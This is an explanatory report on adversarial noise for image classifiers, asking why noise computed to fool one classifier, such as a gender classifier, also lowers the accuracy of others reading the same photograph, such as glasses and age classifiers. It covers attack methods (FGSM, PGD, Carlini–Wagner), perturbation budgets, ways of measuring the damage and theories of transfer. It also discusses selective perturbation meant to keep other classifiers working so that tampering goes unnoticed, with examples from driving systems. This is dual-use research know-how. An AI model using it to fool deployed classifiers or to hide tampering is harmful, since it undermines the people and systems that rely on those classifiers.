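# How adversarial noise aimed at one classifier affects other classifiers of the same data

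## What happens to other classifiers when an input is altered to fool one?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, recording or other input, computed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer. Most research examines how this noise affects the system the attacker is targeting. But a single photograph may pass through several systems, such as one that estimates the person's age and another that detects glasses, and noise meant for one of them reaches them all.

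In *Attack Some while Protecting Others*, Belavadi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that noise aimed at one classifier also made two others less accurate. They trained four neural networks on photographs of celebrities to recognise gender, glasses, age (under 30 or not) and whether a face is pretty. On 993 test photographs, the gender network was right 93.76% of the time. Adding noise computed against that network alone cut its accuracy to 3.73%. On the same altered photographs, the glasses network's accuracy fell from 98.69% to 88.42%, and the age network's from 85.7% to 64.05%.

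The test set held equal numbers of photographs for each answer, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The gender network's score of 3.73% therefore means that the noise reversed almost all of its answers. The age network's answers instead became closer to random, with accuracy falling from about 36 percentage points above chance to 14.

### Classifiers, concepts and noise

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of answers, and a concept is what its developers trained it to recognise, such as age group or whether a person wears glasses. The attacked classifier is the one the noise is meant to fool. A non-attacked classifier is any other classifier that receives the same altered input, and collateral damage is the correct answers it stops giving because of the noise.

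A neural network computes a score for each possible answer and returns the answer with the highest score. During training, developers show it labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, which is large when the scores favour a wrong answer. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Both developers and attackers use the gradient to choose their adjustments. For an attacker, the gradient lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would grow if that value increased slightly.

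An attacker needs the network's design and weights to compute the gradient directly. Belavadi and colleagues assume this white-box access throughout. Carlini and Wagner (2016) also assume it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, arguing that an attacker without it can train a substitute network by querying the real one, then use noise computed on the substitute. The attacker does not need the training data. Fooling the gender classifier also requires nothing from the glasses classifier, so the noise can impair the glasses classifier without anyone knowing that it exists. An attacker who wants to keep the glasses classifier working needs the weights of both classifiers to use Belavadi and colleagues' method.

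This section covers noise added to inputs when a classifier is in use. This noise doesn't change the weights, so the classifier's answers to unaltered inputs stay the same. Noise in the training data, by contrast, changes the weights and can therefore affect the answer to any later input.

### How large the noise may be

With no limit on the noise, an attacker could replace the photograph with another one. Researchers therefore limit the size of the noise to a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure that size with a norm, such as L2 or L∞. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget allows every pixel value to change by up to ε.

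The L2 and L∞ norms can give very different sizes for the same noise. A colour image 224 pixels square, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of about 3.9, and so does switching just fifteen of them from 0 to 1. The L∞ norm is 0.01 for the first change and 1 for the second. Carlini and Wagner note that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

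This affects how to read the damage figures. Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, an earlier version of the 2023 study, give the budgets as 4 for L2 noise and 0.3 for L∞ noise. They explain that the smaller number suffices for L∞ because attacks in that norm are generally stronger. But the two numbers are on different scales. On an image of the size just described, moving every value by 0.3 produces an L2 norm of about 116, or 29 times the L2 budget. Much of the extra strength may therefore come from larger noise. The L∞ budget is also large by the standards of the field. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, use L∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and 0.3 is more than nine times the largest of these. The opening example used the L2 budget.

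### Three ways of computing the noise

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss. The method takes very little computation. Its weakness is that the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and one large step can leave that region.

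Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the noise back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step takes it outside the budget. *Torchattacks* (2020), the documentation of one of the software libraries that Belavadi and colleagues used, adds a random starting point inside the budget and offers the method for both norms. With an L2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Belavadi and colleagues ran 200 steps of length 0.8 inside a budget of 4. Five steps in a straight line would reach the edge of the budget, so most of the run can go into searching along the edge for noise that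 raises the loss further. PGD in this form keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, so the noise may keep growing long after it has fooled the attacked classifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD tends to miss much worse noise. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But the end points lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. Very different patterns of noise can thus fool a classifier about equally well. The effect on other classifiers may depend a good deal on which of these patterns the search reaches.

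The Carlini–Wagner attack reverses the question. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the noise and look for the greatest harm, whereas Carlini and Wagner fix the harm, a chosen wrong answer, and look for the smallest noise that brings it about. They minimise a sum of two terms,

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the noise and f is a function that drops to zero or below exactly when the classifier gives the chosen answer. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the method searches for the smallest c that still succeeds.

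In Belavadi and colleagues' attacks on a gender classifier, the Carlini–Wagner method harmed the glasses classifier more than PGD or FGSM did, although it looks for the smallest sufficient noise and so would be expected to do the least collateral damage. It left gender accuracy at 5.74% and glasses accuracy at 50.15%, which is no better than chance. Under PGD, glasses accuracy was 88.42%. FGSM was weaker against both classifiers, leaving gender accuracy at 36.66% and glasses accuracy at 91.24%. The most likely reason for the Carlini–Wagner result is that the researchers tuned each method for the strongest attack. The Carlini–Wagner method has a parameter, κ, that can be set to produce a confident wrong answer, which takes more noise than the minimum. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to its effect on other classifiers unless its settings are also given.

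### Who else reads the altered input

Several classifiers can come to receive the same input in three quite different arrangements.

In the opening example, each of the four concepts had its own network, and all four networks were trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs. No weights passed between them after training began, but they all started from the ResNet50 design with weights pretrained on other images. Some of what they had in common may come from that starting point rather than from the celebrity photographs.

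In other systems, a single network produces several outputs. Its main part, the backbone, extracts features from the image, and a small output section for each task uses those features. Sharing the backbone saves computation, which makes this design attractive in cars. Guo and colleagues use such networks to label the objects in a street or a room and estimate distances. Noise that disturbs the backbone affects what every output section receives, and *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) cites earlier studies in which an attack on one task lowered performance on the others. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018) compared 40 separate networks, one for each attribute of a face, with a single network that had 40 outputs, using the same photographs.

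The remaining case is unrelated models, which different organisations have built from different data but which receive the same file, such as a profile picture on a social network. This is probably the most common arrangement outside the laboratory, and the results just described do not cover it. Goodfellow and colleagues report that networks with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same altered image, an effect researchers call transfer. But those networks had all learned the same task, while a gender classifier and a glasses classifier have learned different ones. Evidence that noise transfers between two companies' gender classifiers therefore does not establish that it transfers from a gender classifier to a glasses classifier.

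### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, the share of correct answers before the noise minus the share after it, in percentage points. For the glasses classifier in the opening example it is 10.27 points. The measure has a blind spot, because noise can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Ten invented photographs show the effect on a glasses classifier that nobody attacked:

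| Photograph | Glasses in fact | Answer before noise | Answer after noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | right to wrong |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | wrong to right |
| 6 | no | no | no | |
| 7 | no | no | yes | right to wrong |
| 8 | no | no | no | |
| 9 | no | yes | no | wrong to right |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | |

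The classifier gets seven of the ten inputs right both before and after the noise is added, so the accuracy drop is zero. But four of its answers change, so the flip rate, the share of inputs whose answer changes, is 40%. An operator who has the clean originals can compute the flip rate without knowing the true answers, because it only requires comparing the classifier's answers before and after the noise.

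If a classifier has two possible answers, and noise makes *a* correct answers wrong and *b* wrong answers correct among *n* inputs, the accuracy drop is exactly (*a* − *b*)/*n* and the flip rate is exactly (*a* + *b*)/*n*. The published accuracies therefore limit what the flip rates could be, although Belavadi and colleagues do not report them. The glasses classifier had only 13 wrong answers that the noise could correct, so its flip rate must be between 10.3% and 12.9%. The age classifier had 142, so its flip rate could be between 21.7% and 50.3%. The accuracy drop can understate the flip rate by more when a classifier is less accurate to begin with.

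Noise that corrects a classifier's mistakes is not rare. Rozsa and colleagues computed noise against each of their separate face networks and counted how often a change too faint to notice, by their measure of visual similarity, reversed the network's answer. The faster version of their method reversed 36.6% of the correct answers and 72.6% of the wrong ones. Each network was tested on noise aimed at it, so these percentages do not carry over to classifiers that were not attacked. They do suggest that wrong answers tend to be less stable, in which case noise aimed at another classifier would correct mistakes at a higher rate than it spoils correct answers.

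Any noise degrades an image somewhat, so a further measure, excess damage, isolates the effect of aiming the noise. It is the damage from adversarial noise minus the damage from random noise of equal size in the same norm. If adversarial noise does ten points of damage to a glasses classifier and random noise does two, the excess damage is eight points. Random noise usually does little damage because, as Goodfellow and colleagues explain, its many small pushes point in unrelated directions and cancel out on average, while those of adversarial noise line up. Guo and colleagues describe the effect of random noise as mild and roughly even across tasks.

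Belavadi and colleagues suggest that collateral damage may occur because the concepts are correlated or because the added noise simply misleads the other classifiers. Testing random noise of the same size would help to tell these explanations apart. Their baselines include the unaltered photographs and several attack methods but not random noise, so it is unclear how much of the 10.27 points of damage for glasses exceeds what random noise would cause.

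When a network estimates a quantity such as distance, its answers can't be counted as right or wrong, so researchers report the average error before and after adding the noise.

### Who has a stake in it

A person may want to hide one attribute and keep the rest readable. Belavadi and colleagues imagine a shopper whose data goes to several companies, each with its own models for inferring age and gender. She wants recommendations that suit her age but does not want the companies to infer her gender. The 2021 version puts the privacy motive first and gives a more serious example, a classifier that predicts sexual orientation from a profile picture. The noise protects these people, but its collateral damage to other classifiers spoils services they wanted.

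Like the shopper, an attacker who does not want to be caught may want selective perturbation, which is noise that fools some classifiers and leaves others working. A classifier that the designer of the noise deliberately tries to leave working is a protected classifier. If someone alters photographs of high-school students to get them through a job eligibility test, and an age classifier then estimates that the students are thirty, the discrepancy may reveal the alteration. Guo and colleagues give driving examples in which an attacker could corrupt the reading of traffic signs without disrupting lane detection, or remove pedestrians from the map of objects without changing the distance estimates.

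The operator of a non-attacked classifier has the least control over whether it is affected. If a company that only estimates age had received the altered photographs from the opening example, it would have got 636 of them right instead of 851, even though no attacker was interested in its system and it had no reason to suspect one. Belavadi and colleagues call this a contagion effect and say that earlier work overlooked it. An operator who runs several classifiers on the same input is somewhat better placed to notice tampering, because inconsistent answers are a sign of it, but successfully protecting the non-attacked classifiers removes that sign along with the damage.

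## Why does noise aimed at one classifier move another?

The effect is easiest to follow with two linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. If w is the vector of weights, adding noise δ to an image changes the score by w · δ, the sum of each pixel value's change times its weight.

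Suppose two such classifiers, with weights w₁ and w₂, read the same photograph and both correctly answer "yes". Their margins, m₁ and m₂, are the amounts by which their scores exceed zero. An attacker wants to flip the first answer with as little L2 noise as possible. The cheapest way is to change every pixel value in proportion to its weight, in whichever direction lowers the score, because any other pattern spends part of its length on changes that leave the first score alone. The noise then runs along w₁, pointing backwards, and its length must be just over

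‖δ‖ = m₁ / ‖w₁‖

The same noise lowers the second score by

‖δ‖ · ‖w₂‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between w₁ and w₂. The cosine is 1 if the two sets of weights point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The second answer flips when this fall exceeds m₂.

Suppose two classifiers have weight vectors of length 1, with a cosine of 0.645 between them (an angle of about 50 degrees). The first has a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 0.5. Noise of length 1 aimed at the first classifier brings its score to zero. The same noise lowers the second score by 0.645, from 0.5 to −0.145, which flips the second answer. The second classifier fails before the first, when the noise reaches a length of about 0.775. An angle like this can arise when two concepts often occur together in the training data.

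The direction of the push matters as much as its size. If the second classifier had correctly answered "no", the same noise would have pushed its score further below zero and made the answer more secure. If its "yes" had been a mistake, the noise would have corrected it.

The example also uses the smallest noise that works. PGD with a budget of 4 would produce noise of length 4, and at that length any cosine above 0.125 flips the second classifier's answer. Noise much larger than the minimum can therefore flip that answer even when alignment is weak.

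For small changes around one image, a deep network's score behaves roughly like a linear classifier's, with the gradient, which varies from image to image, in place of the fixed weights w. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that the cosine between two models' gradients is a good guide to how well noise carries over between them. It is only a relative guide, because the damage also depends on the size of the second model's gradient, which corresponds to ‖w₂‖ in the formula. Good accuracy does not guarantee a high cosine. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, point out that equally accurate classifiers can draw very different boundaries, so noise that fools one may have no effect on another.

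### How much alignment would chance produce?

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, and its typical size is 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a colour image with 150,528 values, that is about 0.0026. At that cosine, the noise in the example above would have to be 194 times as long to flip the second answer as to flip the first.

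Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, calculate the same quantity for a related case, in which an attacker adds noise to one network's internal representation and a second network holds a randomly rotated copy. The harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first is exactly the cosine of an angle. This cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the noise is as likely to help the second network as to hurt it. Applying their bound to 150,528 dimensions gives a chance of less than one in a trillion that the cosine is above 0.02 or below -0.02.

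L∞ noise gives a similar result. The best attack on a linear classifier moves every pixel value by the full ε, against the sign of its weight, and lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights follow a bell curve and w₁ has length 1, that sum is about 310, so an ε of 0.0032 is enough to overcome a margin of 1. For a second classifier with unrelated weights, the effects of these pixel changes mostly cancel, and its score typically moves by only about ε, far less than its margin of 0.5. Noise of the same size with randomly chosen signs would move it just as far.

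L∞ noise can increase collateral damage because it moves every pixel by the full amount, including pixels that hardly matter to the attacked classifier. For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the classifiers have weights w₁ = (1, 0.01) and w₂ = (0, 1). L2 noise of length 1 aimed at the first classifier lowers its score by about 1 and the second classifier's score by about 0.01. L∞ noise with ε = 1 lowers the first score by 1.01 and the second by 1. The cosine between the weights is about 0.01 in both cases, so it is a poor guide to damage from L∞ noise when the two classifiers rely on different parts of the image.

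The chance estimate treats all directions as equally likely, but trained networks probably concentrate their gradients in far fewer directions, such as those that change edges or the area around the eyes. If two gradients were random within a shared set of 1,000 dimensions, their typical cosine would be 0.032. That could be enough to flip the second classifier's answer, since a cosine of 0.025 does so when both classifiers' boundaries are only 0.1 away and the L2 budget is 4. However, this explanation assumes that the two networks already share a small set of sensitive directions, and chance doesn't explain why they would.

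### What could unrelated classifiers have in common?

The most obvious possible explanation is that classifiers share low-level features. Networks for almost any visual concept use edges, colours and textures, so noise that disturbs an edge for one may disturb it for another. Belavadi and colleagues used Shapley values, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an answer, and found that different classifiers relied on some of the same pixels. After they added PGD noise aimed at the gender classifier, the pixels that the glasses classifier had relied on no longer stood out.

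Overlap in the pixels that two classifiers use does not by itself show that the classifiers are aligned. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two pixels but have a cosine of zero. Overlap makes collateral damage possible, but the damage also depends on whether the two classifiers respond to changes in those pixels in the same way. Belavadi and colleagues assume that their classifiers are partially dependent, reasoning that an attack on one of several fully independent classifiers would not affect the others.

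A second possible explanation is that the face classifiers all started from the same pretrained network. Further training may have left much of that network in place, so that all of them kept some of the same sensitive directions. Evidence from text suggests that a shared start is not enough by itself. In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adapted the language model BERT to five collections of text and attacked the version trained on IMDB film reviews. For each of the other four versions, they divided the harm from this attack by the harm from an equally large attack made for that version. For two linear classifiers, this ratio would be the absolute value of the cosine. The ratio was 0.743 for a second set of film reviews and 0.562 for Yelp reviews, but 0.295 for a set of news articles and 0.028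 for fake-news detection.

Noise can also carry over between networks that learned the same task from different starting weights. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Pixel noise computed for some copies worked about as well or slightly less well on the others. Neither experiment tests image networks that learned different concepts.

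The remaining possible explanation is that noise with a large budget degrades the image for every classifier, whichever one it targets. Some of Belavadi and colleagues' L∞ results fit this explanation. On a second collection of faces, PGD noise aimed at the gender classifier cut the accuracy of an ethnicity classifier from 100% to 58.5%, and noise aimed at the age classifier cut it to 58.7%. With FGSM on the celebrity photographs, the prettiness classifier scored 68.18% whether the attack targeted the gender classifier or the glasses classifier. The two numbers in each pair would probably differ more if the target mattered much. However, features shared by all the classifiers could also produce equal damage, so these results are only suggestive.

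Three changes to the experiment would separate these causes:

| Main cause of the damage | Random noise of equal size | A much smaller budget | Networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared low-level features | does far less damage | some damage remains | damage remains |
| Common pretrained start | does far less damage | some damage remains | damage shrinks |
| Plain degradation | does about as much damage | damage disappears | damage remains |

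The comparison with random noise is imperfect even at equal size, because adversarial noise, unlike pure random noise, tends to have visible structure. A useful control would be to subtract the adversarial noise from the photograph instead of adding it, which keeps the noise's size and texture but, in the linear picture, reverses its effect on every classifier. If adding and subtracting the noise harmed the non-attacked classifier equally, degradation would be the better explanation. All three causes may well act together, with degradation becoming the main cause as the noise budget grows.

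### Theories of transfer between models

The theory of transfer grew out of the narrower problem of why noise made for one classifier fools another that has learned the same task. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues gave an influential early answer in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They looked for many mutually perpendicular directions of noise, each aligned closely enough with the gradient to fool the classifier. On handwritten digits, they found about 44 such directions per image for one simple network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second. For a pair of convolutional networks, the kind more commonly used on images, they found about 15 directions, of which about 2 also fooled the second network.

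If the noise can be four times the minimum size needed to flip a linear classifier's answer, 16 mutually perpendicular directions can each flip it, since the number of such directions grows with the square of that ratio. This may partly explain why Mądry and colleagues' repeated searches ended so far apart.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. When they moved from an image of a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from it. Noise that overshoots the first boundary by a modest amount therefore crosses both.

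*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation for why separately trained models are so alike. Under this proposal, images contain patterns that predict the label well but that people do not notice, and small noise can reverse these patterns. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using them. Two classifiers trained on similar data will learn similar patterns, so noise that reverses the patterns one classifier uses will also reverse those the other uses.

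To test this, they added small noise to CIFAR-10 training images until an ordinary classifier gave a randomly chosen answer, then relabelled each image with that answer. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, but a fresh classifier trained on it got 63.3% of the unaltered test images right, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The noise must have carried real information about the classes. They then compared five network designs and found that the designs that learned more from such images were also more easily fooled by noise made for the original classifier.

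The explanation does not cover all adversarial noise. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite another researcher's noise, which fools a classifier without using such patterns and does not transfer to other classifiers. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes a different part of the explanation, arguing that the patterns people overlook rest on the same structure as the ones they see.

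Applied to classifiers of different concepts, these theories predict that noise aimed at gender will damage a glasses classifier only to the extent that patterns useful for one are useful for the other. Tramèr and colleagues consider the extreme case of two models that use separate parts of the input, and conclude that noise made specifically for one would not affect the other. In a less artificial version, they marked images of the digits 3 and 7 with two pixels that only one of two model types could use. Before the change, noise transferred between the models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, neither model's noise worked on the other, though each model was still easy to fool with noise made for it.

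### Recent work on different tasks

There is less research on transfer between tasks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, describes transfer across domains, where both the task and the meaning of the labels change, as the most challenging setting. That is encouraging for anyone running a classifier that isn't the target, although the review is about attackers who are trying to make noise transfer. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents a single pattern of noise intended to work across different images, models and tasks for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Success would show that some directions harm many tasks, but not how often an attack on one task finds them by accident.

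Liang and colleagues' theory is more useful for accidental damage. They prove that how well noise transfers between two models is related to how closely one model's gradients can match the other's after a linear adjustment. Closely matched gradients also go with closely matched outputs, which make one model easier to adapt to the other's task. Their text experiment loosely fits this theory. The version of BERT most affected by the attack on film reviews was also the easiest to retrain for film reviews, at 89.34% accuracy, and the least affected was the hardest, at 84.06%. Ease of retraining might therefore be a simple way to predict collateral damage.

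*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed recent account. A network often has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions, so it gives them directions that are not quite perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. For example, three features spread evenly in two dimensions are 120 degrees apart. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, pushing the internal state one unit along the first feature lowers the reading of each of the others by half a unit. In three dimensions, all three features could be perpendicular, and the push would affect only the first.

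Stevinson and colleagues first tested this on a small artificial task in which they knew exactly which inputs were evidence for which class. The noise PGD found matched the noise they had calculated from the arrangement of the features, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. An attack also changed inputs belonging to unrelated classes, in proportion to the overlap between those classes' directions and the intended change. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded when the network had as many dimensions as classes.

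They found the same pattern in image classifiers trained from scratch. Noise that made a classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on these other classes was 0.89 when they limited the network's last layer to two dimensions, and 0.16 when they gave it ten. Limiting the layer this way is artificial, but increasing weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without it.

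This is close to a mechanism for collateral damage, but it leaves two gaps. First, it describes how noise affects other classes within one network, while a glasses classifier and a gender classifier may be separate networks. For noise to transfer between networks, they must arrange their features alike. In the artificial task, that depended on the training data. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when they were linked in pairs, and 98% when all of them followed a common pattern. But those networks had learned the same task. Second, Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, and other weaknesses may matter more in large networks with spare capacity.

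Adversarial training means training a classifier on perturbed inputs so that it resists them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that ordinary models have about twice as much interference between features as adversarially trained ones, and that attacked images activate many interfering features at once only in the ordinary models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that adversarially trained classifiers resemble one another more closely than ordinary ones do in where they remain sensitive. This similarity was consistently positive, even across different designs, and plain PGD transferred between them about as well as a method built for transfer. Between ordinary classifiers, the similarity was near zero and noise transferred weakly. So adversarial training might reduce the spread of noise within a network while making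 it easier for noise to pass between networks. The weak transfer between ordinary classifiers is also hard to reconcile with the earlier theories, in which similar training data should be enough to make noise carry over.

### Which concepts does an attacked image activate?

Linear probes show more directly how noise affects other concepts. A probe is a small linear classifier that uses a network's internal activity at one layer to predict whether some concept is present. In this report's terms, it is a non-attacked classifier built on the attacked network.

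An exploratory test of this kind used a fruit and vegetable classifier built on CLIP, with probes for simple colours and shapes at each layer. Repeated small FGSM steps changed the classifier's label for a picture of a lemon to "tomato". In the last layer, the output of the oval probe gradually fell and that of the sphere probe rose. The sphere probe's output did not change in the first or middle layer. When the attack instead changed a lemon's label to "banana", the yellow probe's output did not change in any of the three layers.

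The noise therefore changed the concept on which the two fruits differ, but not the one they share. Plain degradation would not be so selective, and the late appearance of the change suggests that the damage in this case did not come from a general loss of low-level detail. This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a few individual images. The probes may also have learned something other than their labels. In a collection of fruit, a probe for "sphere" could work largely by recognising tomatoes and other round produce, and a rise in its output would then show only that the classifier now identifies the fruit as a tomato. Probes trained on objects outside the attacked classifier's categories would avoid this problem.

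## Why do correlated concepts make the damage worse?

Noise aimed at one linear classifier harms another when their weights point in similar directions. Training on correlated labels can make the weights similar, because evidence of one concept then helps a classifier recognise the other. If people wearing lipstick are often labelled "attractive" in a set of photographs, an attractiveness classifier can gain accuracy by detecting lipstick. Noise that hides the lipstick would then mislead both the lipstick classifier and the attractiveness classifier.

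### A model with two features

A small model shows how large the effect can be, although it is far simpler than any real network. Suppose every image has two labels, y₁ and y₂. Each is +1 or −1, and both values are equally common. The correlation between the labels, ρ, is then the share of images on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Each label shows up in a feature of its own, together with some random error of variance σ²:

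x₁ = y₁ + e₁ and x₂ = y₂ + e₂

A least-squares classifier for the first label computes the score ax₁ + bx₂, using the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the score and y₁. These weights satisfy two equations:

(1 + σ²)a + ρb = 1

ρa + (1 + σ²)b = ρ

Solving these equations gives a and b in the ratio (1 + σ² − ρ²) to ρσ². The classifier for the second label has the same two weights in reverse order.

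The weight b measures how much the classifier relies on the other concept as a proxy. It is zero if ρ is zero, because the other feature then carries no information about the first label. It is also zero if σ² is zero, because the classifier's own feature then determines the label. So correlation makes the classifiers overlap only when their own features are unreliable.

The cosine between the two sets of weights is 2ab/(a² + b²), which gives these values:

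| Correlation ρ | No error | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 1 | Very large error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

When two concepts have a correlation of 0.6, their classifiers can be perpendicular or closely aligned, depending on how clearly each concept shows in the image. Glasses are usually easy to see and age often isn't, so a glasses classifier should rely less on proxies. That may be one reason noise aimed at the gender classifier lowered accuracy by 10 points for the glasses classifier and 22 for the age classifier, although the glasses classifier probably also had larger margins.

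Belavadi and colleagues write that attacking one of two correlated concepts inevitably affects the other. In the model, this is true unless the features are free of error, but the effect can be very small. In the 2021 version of their study, they add that noise may also affect classifiers of unrelated concepts. The model cannot produce this effect, so damage to unrelated concepts would need another cause, such as shared low-level features or plain degradation of the image.

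With an L∞ budget, even a weak proxy matters, as in the earlier two-pixel example. The strongest L∞ attack on this model moves both scores by the same amount, ε(a + b), as long as b is above zero. With ρ = 0.6 and σ² = 0.1, L2 noise moves the second score only 16% as far as the first, while L∞ noise moves both scores equally. This difference would probably be smaller in real images, which spread each concept over many pixels.

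A classifier that gives up the proxy loses some accuracy. If ρ is 0.6 and the errors follow a bell curve with σ² = 1, the least-squares classifier is right on 86.5% of unaltered images, compared with 84.1% for a classifier that uses only its own feature. But two classifiers that use only their own features are perpendicular, so L2 noise aimed at one does not affect the other.

Yang, Han and Zhang (2021), in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*, describe the same trade-off for multi-label classifiers, which give a separate yes-or-no answer for each label. They trained linear classifiers on a cyber-security dataset of 966 entries with 16 labels, and added a penalty that discourages noise from carrying over between labels. As they increased the penalty, the average absolute cosine between the labels' weights fell from 0.23 to 0.12. These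 averages include each label's cosine with itself, which is always 1. Without these self-comparisons, the average fell from about 0.18 to 0.06.

The F1 score counts both missed labels and false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect answers. With the penalty, F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.53 on data altered to flip as many labels as possible. On unaltered data it fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and a version that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones fell further, from 0.66 to 0.46. Classifiers for rare labels may have relied most on proxies because they had few examples to learn from. The penalty also shrinks the classifiers' gradients, which makes them more resistant to any noise, so lower alignment may explain only part of the improvement.

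### When the labels disagree

The damage to the second classifier depends on both the angle between the weights and how often the two labels agree. If the cosine of that angle is positive, noise aimed at the first classifier harms the second when the labels agree, but pushes it further towards its correct answer when they disagree. The labels agree on (1 + ρ)/2 of the images, which is 80% when ρ is 0.6.

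With σ² = 1 again, L2 noise of length 1 cuts the attacked classifier's accuracy from 86.5% to 55.8%. It affects the second classifier as follows:

| Images | Share of all images | Accuracy before noise | Accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels agree | 80% | 90.0% | 73.8% |
| Labels disagree | 20% | 72.4% | 89.3% |
| All | 100% | 86.5% | 76.9% |

Accuracy falls by 9.6 points overall, but it falls by 16 points on images where the labels agree and rises by 17 where they disagree. The flip rate is 16.3%. Where the labels disagree, accuracy starts low because the proxy points to the wrong answer, and it rises because the noise weakens the proxy's influence. Yang and colleagues also note that noise can make some labels' correct answers more secure. Their measure of vulnerability counts this effect as zero because it includes only labels that an attack could flip.

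Correlation therefore increases the damage both by aligning the classifiers and by making their labels agree more often. The average push against the second classifier's correct answer is ρ times the cosine of the angle between the classifiers. When ρ doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, this push grows about fourfold, from 0.09 to 0.39. A negative correlation does as much harm as a positive one of the same size, because the cosine and the typical relation between the labels both change sign, leaving their product the same.

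The choice of test images can hide these effects. If a test set held equal numbers of all four combinations of labels, the second classifier's accuracy would be 81.2% before the noise and 81.5% after it, even though the noise would have changed 16.5% of its answers. Reporting accuracy separately for images whose two labels agree and for those whose labels disagree would reveal both effects.

Accuracy can also help distinguish a directed push from plain degradation. As the noise grows in the model, the second classifier eventually always gives the answer opposite to the first label, and its accuracy falls towards 20%. A classifier that can no longer make out the image would score about 50% on a balanced test set. In the L∞ attacks by Belavadi and colleagues, the age classifier scored 40.79% under noise aimed at gender and 43.2% under noise aimed at glasses. With 993 photographs, both scores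 are too far below 50% to be due to chance, so degradation alone can't easily explain them.

### Correlation and logical links

Lipstick and attractiveness are only statistically linked, so someone could collect photographs in which the two were unrelated. But nobody could collect images of odd zeros or of clean-shaven people with goatees, because zero is even and a goatee is a beard.

The size of a correlation doesn't show whether a logical rule connects two concepts. If all ten digits are equally common, "zero" and "even" have a correlation of only 0.33, although every zero is even. "Even" and "five or more" have a correlation of −0.2 because only two of the five digits from 5 to 9 are even, although no rule connects the two concepts.

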